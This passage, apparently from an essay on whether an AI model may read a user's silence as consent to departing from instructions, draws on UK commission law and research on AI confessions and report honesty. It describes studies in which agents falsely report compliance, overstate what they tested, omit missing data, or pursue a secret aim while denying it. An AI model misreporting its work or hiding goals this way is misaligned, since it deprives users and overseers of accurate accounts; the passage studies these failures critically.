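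The UK Supreme Court allowed the company's appeal on January 9, 2026 (Gowling WLG, *Supreme Court allows appeal in landmark energy commission case*). It gave no new reasons because both sides had agreed on the outcome in light of *Hopcraft* (UK Supreme Court, *Decision on allowing the appeal*). Grant and Turner (2025) write in *Orthodox bribery* that a half-secret commission is now as much a bribe as a fully secret one. They represented Expert Tooling, but the *Hopcraft* judgment supports their claim.

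The customers in *Hopcraft* lost their bribery claims because the car dealers who arranged their loans owed them no duty of loyalty. One customer, Mr Johnson, still won under a statute on unfair credit relationships. The undisclosed commission was 55 per cent of the total charge for his credit. He had not read any of the dealer's documents, and according to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), the justices weighed this against him. But they doubted that a lender could expect a commercially unsophisticated customer to read and understand such documents, and noted that the relevant statements were not prominent. An assistant that reports a deviation at the bottom of a long digest has similar reason to doubt that the user will read it.

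### Do developers owe their users loyalty?

The commission cases apply only to *fiduciaries*, people who have undertaken to act with single-minded loyalty to someone else. If the developers of AI assistants were fiduciaries for their users, they would owe those users a duty of candour.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that many developers of AI assistants are fiduciaries of their users. A developer decides how the assistant behaves and can change it at any time. Users can't inspect those decisions, and they come to rely on the assistant over months of use. Lange accepts that this kind of control is not enough to make a developer a fiduciary, since employers have it over employees without being their fiduciaries. But Lange argues that the developer has also in effect undertaken to act for the user, by designing an assistant that presents itself as being on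 the user's side and invites the user to depend on it.

*Hopcraft* supplies a good argument against this. The justices held that neither trust nor dependence creates a fiduciary duty by itself, and they were reluctant to infer a promise of selflessness from a deal in which everyone was plainly pursuing their own interests. The dealers' offer to find their customers a suitable loan was not an offer to put the customers first. A developer selling a monthly subscription could make a similar argument. Lange could answer that people expect a car dealer to want a sale, whereas they expect an assistant to work for them. That distinction is fair, but it is better evidence of what users expect than of what developers have promised.

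Lange's duties also fall on the developer and concern matters such as telling users about material changes to the product. They would not by themselves determine what an assistant must say about two preprints.

The assistant has to report the change before it can treat the user's silence as consent, even if nobody owes the user loyalty. A car dealer owes his customer no special loyalty, but he still can't claim she agreed to an extended warranty he never mentioned.

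Published rules from OpenAI and Anthropic already call for this kind of disclosure. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the assistant to be open about any shortcomings when it can't or won't do all that the user asked. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be honest about what it did and didn't do, and treats passing off a watered-down result as the real thing as a form of dishonesty. An assistant that added preprints without telling the user would break both rules. Neither passage, however, covers what the assistant may conclude if the user doesn't answer.

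### Training models to confess

An assistant can report a deviation only if it recognizes one and its training has not taught it to keep quiet. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report its own deviations. After the model has answered a user, a system message can ask it for a separate *confession* that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any hard judgement calls. Another model scores the confession, and that score never affects the reward for the original answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting a deviation.

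In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although even the first count was wrong. It then wrote in its confession that it had not kept to the word counts.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in half of the cases, it would have failed to admit about 9 per cent of its misbehaviour. OpenAI says that nearly all these failures occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. An assistant that had lost track of the instruction "only peer-reviewed" would probably also fail to report its deviation.

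Confessions don't prevent misbehaviour either. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare them to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in. The model collects a reward for the tip and keeps the reward it earned by misbehaving (quoted in Willison, 2026). A confession also goes to whoever requests it, so the person who wanted the letter would still see only "(12)" after the first sentence unless the developer passed the confession on.

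Another method trains models to answer honestly when asked. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the model answered a factual question, rightly or wrongly, and then truthfully told the user whether its answer was correct. They then gave it tasks with a secret aim, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told it to keep the aim confidential. Before this training, the model always denied having a secret aim. Afterwards it almost always admitted it, and it made false admissions at most 1 per cent of the time. But it still pursued the secret aims about as often as before, and a user who suspects nothing has no reason to ask about them.

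Training a model to confess could also make it worse at its main task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a separate add-on that stays off while the model does the task.

Some models confess to traits that nobody trained them to have. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B about four traits, including a habit of making up citations, and the model falsely confessed in 17.5 to 20 per cent of its answers on each. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5 per cent. If an assistant kept confessing to using preprints it had not used, the user would soon start skipping its reports. Naming the papers in each report helps, because the user can then check whether the report is true.

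Telling a model to be honest works in many situations but not all. In one test described in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a search tool accepted a second, broader query but never returned any results for it. The user then asked a question that only the broader search could answer. None of GPT-5.5's 200 reports mentioned the missing data, whether or not the prompt included "Be honest in your response." Asking for a structured record with a section for unfinished items seems not to have solved the problem, since, judging by the title, the record mirrored the prose.

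### Would users drown in reports?

An assistant perhaps shouldn't report every deviation, even if it could, because users may stop reading. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with their logs in 5,115 sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A report that covered everything would be as long as the log, and the log was of little use to the user in Case B.

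That is a good reason not to report every *action*, but deviations from an instruction should be much rarer. If a user receives twenty reports of deviations a week, the assistant is deviating too often, and shortening the reports won't fix that.

Leaving facts out of a report can also change the supervisor's next instruction. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) tested this with programs that acted as supervisors, reading coding agents' reports and giving the next instruction. Supplying a fact the report had omitted changed the instruction 18.9 percentage points more often than repeating one the programs already had. The study did not show that the extra facts improved the finished work, partly because the agents had already solved many of the tasks.

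A developer may also object that some deviations are too trivial to mention. A sensible test, which *Anangel* suggests, is whether knowing the missing fact could reasonably change what the person does. If a user asks for summaries of at most 200 words and one comes to 206, knowing about the extra words usually wouldn't change what the user does, but it would if they paste each summary into a form that cuts off the end. The assistant may not know about the form, and it is judging its own work, so it should not be quick to call a deviation trivial. A user who writes "only" has already indicated that exceptions matter. For the 206-word summary, a note at the end of the digest would probably be enough.

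The most serious objection is that constant interruptions defeat the purpose of delegating. This applies to questions more than to reports, since a line at the top of a digest the user was going to read anyway doesn't interrupt them. Liu measured the burden of questions in the booking tasks. Two simple programs that followed fixed rules completed every task as the user wanted, but the one that asked at every step asked about two unnecessary questions per task, while the one that asked only when the user's rules required it asked no unnecessary ones.

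The 17 language models did worse than either program, and the models that followed the user's wishes best also tended to ask the fewest unnecessary questions (a rank correlation of −0.67). The correlation was partly due to the weakest models repeating themselves, but it was only slightly weaker when Liu left out the two that did so most.

Liu also changed the prompts of two of the models. Telling the models not to bother the user lowered their success rates by 4 points each. Telling them to ask when unsure raised the rates by 3 or 4 points, which could be chance. Neither prompt changed the number of unnecessary questions by more than 0.3 per task. A checklist of what the agent had to get right helped more, raising success by 9 points for one model and 5 for the other. A developer who tells an assistant to leave people alone may therefore make it somewhat less obedient without saving users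 much time. But Liu's simulated users, unlike real ones, never got tired of questions.

Users can avoid some questions by deciding in advance. In Liu's study, agents tried to cancel a subscription through an obstructive website. When the user's instructions included a sentence ruling out special offers and pauses, none of 1,343 attempts ended with the agent accepting one. Without that sentence, 168 did.

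### What an adequate report contains

An accurate report can still fail to tell the user that anything is wrong. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) sorted 99 final reports that agents wrote after breaking a rule, all from five of the models that broke rules most often. In 44, the agent falsely reported that it had complied, and in 2 it left the violation out. In another 35, the agent described what it had done without mentioning that this broke a rule. Only 18 disclosed the violation, some with a justification. Other models did better, and Qwen 3.8 27B never falsely reported compliance in its ten runs.

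The 35 descriptions are the most relevant to the digest, because an assistant could easily write one without stating anything false. A bad first line might read:

> This week's digest draws on a wider range of sources to bring you the latest findings.

This makes the deviation sound like an improvement, and nobody could tell from it that the digest contains preprints. "Sources now include preprints" is better, but it would still have been one of the 35. A user who had forgotten the instruction might read it, think "good", and move on. A good version is longer:

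> You asked me to cite only peer-reviewed papers, but papers 3 and 7 this week are preprints, which I have marked. I included them because I found no reviewed paper on the new sleep trial. If you reply "journals only" by Thursday, I will send a corrected issue. Otherwise, I will include marked preprints on this trial again next week.

It begins with the instruction because a user who has forgotten it, as in Case C, can't otherwise know there is anything to object to. It then identifies the two papers so the user can look at them. The reason helps the user judge whether the problem is likely to recur and lets them correct the assistant if they know of a reviewed paper it missed.

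The last two sentences of the good version state how the user can object, by when, and what will happen if they don't. Without them, a user who reads the line has no reason to think the assistant is waiting for an answer. The deadline has to suit the reader. Thursday is reasonable for someone who reads the digest every Monday, but not for someone who saves it for the weekend.

The assistant should also claim no more than it has checked. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested whether a plugin would start, using a mock client instead of the real one. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the user's next attempt hung. An honest report would have stated only that the test with the mock client had passed. Similarly, an assistant whose search finds no reviewed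 paper should write "I found no reviewed paper", because "no reviewed paper exists" might be false.

Finally, the report belongs at the top of the digest, because the user would probably miss the same four sentences in a log or below the fortieth paper.

### Case D: the first line reported the change

If the first line was "Sources now include preprints", the user's silence is not approval. A user who read it knew about the preprints, but may have forgotten the instruction and could not tell from the line that a reply would make any difference. They can no longer complain that the assistant hid the preprints, but they have not agreed to anything more.

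The better line makes the question harder, because a user who read it and deliberately stayed silent through Thursday has consented by Simmons's standards. The assistant can only estimate how likely that is.

Suppose the better line gives a 0.9 chance that the user takes in the report, and a 0.95 chance that a user who takes it in and disapproves will object, since replying takes two words. By the formula from the previous section, silence then raises the chance of approval from 0.5 to 0.87. But if this user wrote "only peer-reviewed", and the chance therefore starts at 0.1, silence raises it to only 0.43. Even after an excellent report, silence can't outweigh a clear instruction unless the assistant has some other reason to expect approval. A recent request from the user for the newest results on the sleep trial might be such a reason.

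The better line also reduces the harm of a wrong guess. In the earlier example, an unwanted preprint did ten units of harm and a welcome one did one unit of good, so the assistant needed to be about 91 per cent sure. Much of that harm came from users citing a preprint without realizing it was one, which a clear label makes less likely. If labelling cuts the harm to two units, the assistant needs to be only 67 per cent sure, so it could continue with an estimate of 0.87 but not with 0.43.

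So in Case D, the assistant may keep using marked preprints about the sleep trial only if its report was like the better line and it already had good reason to think this user would welcome them. Otherwise it should go back to journals. It can take silence as a reason to continue for now, but the instruction still stands, and the user can enforce it at any time.

The assistant could have avoided the problem by treating silence as a refusal. It could leave the preprints out and end the digest with a note: "I found two preprints on the sleep trial and left them out, as you asked. Reply 'include' if you want them." A user who never reads the note still gets the digest they ordered. They might miss a useful preprint, but they accepted that risk when they wrote the instruction. For most changes that can wait a week, asking first is better than deviating and reporting it afterwards.

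### Case E: the user replied about something else

In Case E, the user wrote back to ask for shorter summaries and did not mention the preprints. The reply is some evidence that they are reading the digest, and it shows that they know how to complain. They could have added "and no preprints" with almost no extra effort. If the first line was the better one, Case E is therefore stronger evidence of approval than Case D.

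It is not much stronger, though, because someone who finds the summaries too long has probably not read everything. The reply is also slight evidence against consent. By changing one instruction, the user has shown that they expect the assistant to follow instructions, and they may assume that the ones they didn't mention still apply.

Some replies would be better evidence. If the user wrote "paper 7 was excellent, more like that", and the digest had marked paper 7 as a preprint, the assistant could reasonably think the user had noticed the label and didn't mind. If paper 7 had no label, the same praise would be no better evidence than the thanks from Kongsilp's customers.

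If the digest never reported the preprints, the reply adds almost no evidence of consent. The user is in the same position as in Case A or Case C, except that we know they opened the digest.

In any version of Case E, the assistant can easily find out what the user wants. It has to answer the message anyway, so it can write, "I'll keep the summaries shorter. Do you also want me to keep including preprints, or go back to journals only?" The question hardly interrupts a user who is already in the conversation. An assistant that doesn't ask and then relies on the user's silence has a much weaker excuse than one whose user never wrote.

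### What silence can permit

Preprints are a mild case because the user can skip a paper or ask for a corrected issue if the assistant guesses wrong. Silence after a good report may be enough evidence of consent for a change like that, but an assistant should need better evidence as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo.

An agent that plans to share personal information should treat that step as permanent, even if it can reverse the rest of the task. Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that gives a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table, and books another. The failed booking leaves nothing to cancel, but the first restaurant still has the address.

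It also matters whether the assistant is relying on silence to excuse a past deviation or to permit another. Silence about last week's preprints is weak evidence that the user has forgiven their inclusion, because complaining would not change what the user has already read. The assistant doesn't need to know whether it has been forgiven, as long as it remains ready to send a corrected issue, but it does need permission to depart from the instruction again. Section 8.06's requirement of a specific subject usefully limits what silence can permit. Silence about preprints on the sleep trial may cover next week's preprints on the same trial, but not preprints on every topic, and certainly not blog posts.

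The table applies this to requests that an assistant might add to the first line of a digest. In each case, the report is clear, the deadline is reasonable and nobody replies.

| What the assistant proposes | May it go ahead? |
|---|---|
| Leave marked preprints in an issue it has already sent | Yes, but it should still correct the issue if asked |
| Include marked preprints on the same trial next week | Only if it already had good reason to expect approval |
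| Drop "only peer-reviewed" for good | No, it needs a yes |
| Pay $40 for an article | No, it needs a yes, unless the user has set a budget that covers it |
| Send the digest to the user's colleagues | No, it needs a yes |
| Delete the user's old digests to save space | No, it needs a yes |

Dropping the instruction is on the list of actions that need a yes, even though the user could restore it in one line. The user would first have to notice the change without help, as in Case A, because an assistant that no longer has the instruction will not report further deviations from it.

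An explicit yes is also necessary when the user has asked the assistant to check with them first. Silence can't satisfy that instruction, because the user still hasn't answered the question. In some of Liu's tasks, according to the user's notes, the user was undecided about a requirement and wanted the agent to ask before booking. The agents asked in only 46 per cent of those tasks.

Jenkins and colleagues suggest that a click on "yes" may not be enough for the most sensitive decisions, and that the system should make users prove who they are, as a bank does before a large transfer. That protects against impostors and stray clicks, but the question still has to be clear. The investigator at the university lab who wrote "continué" was a real user sending a real message, but had not been asked whether to install anything.
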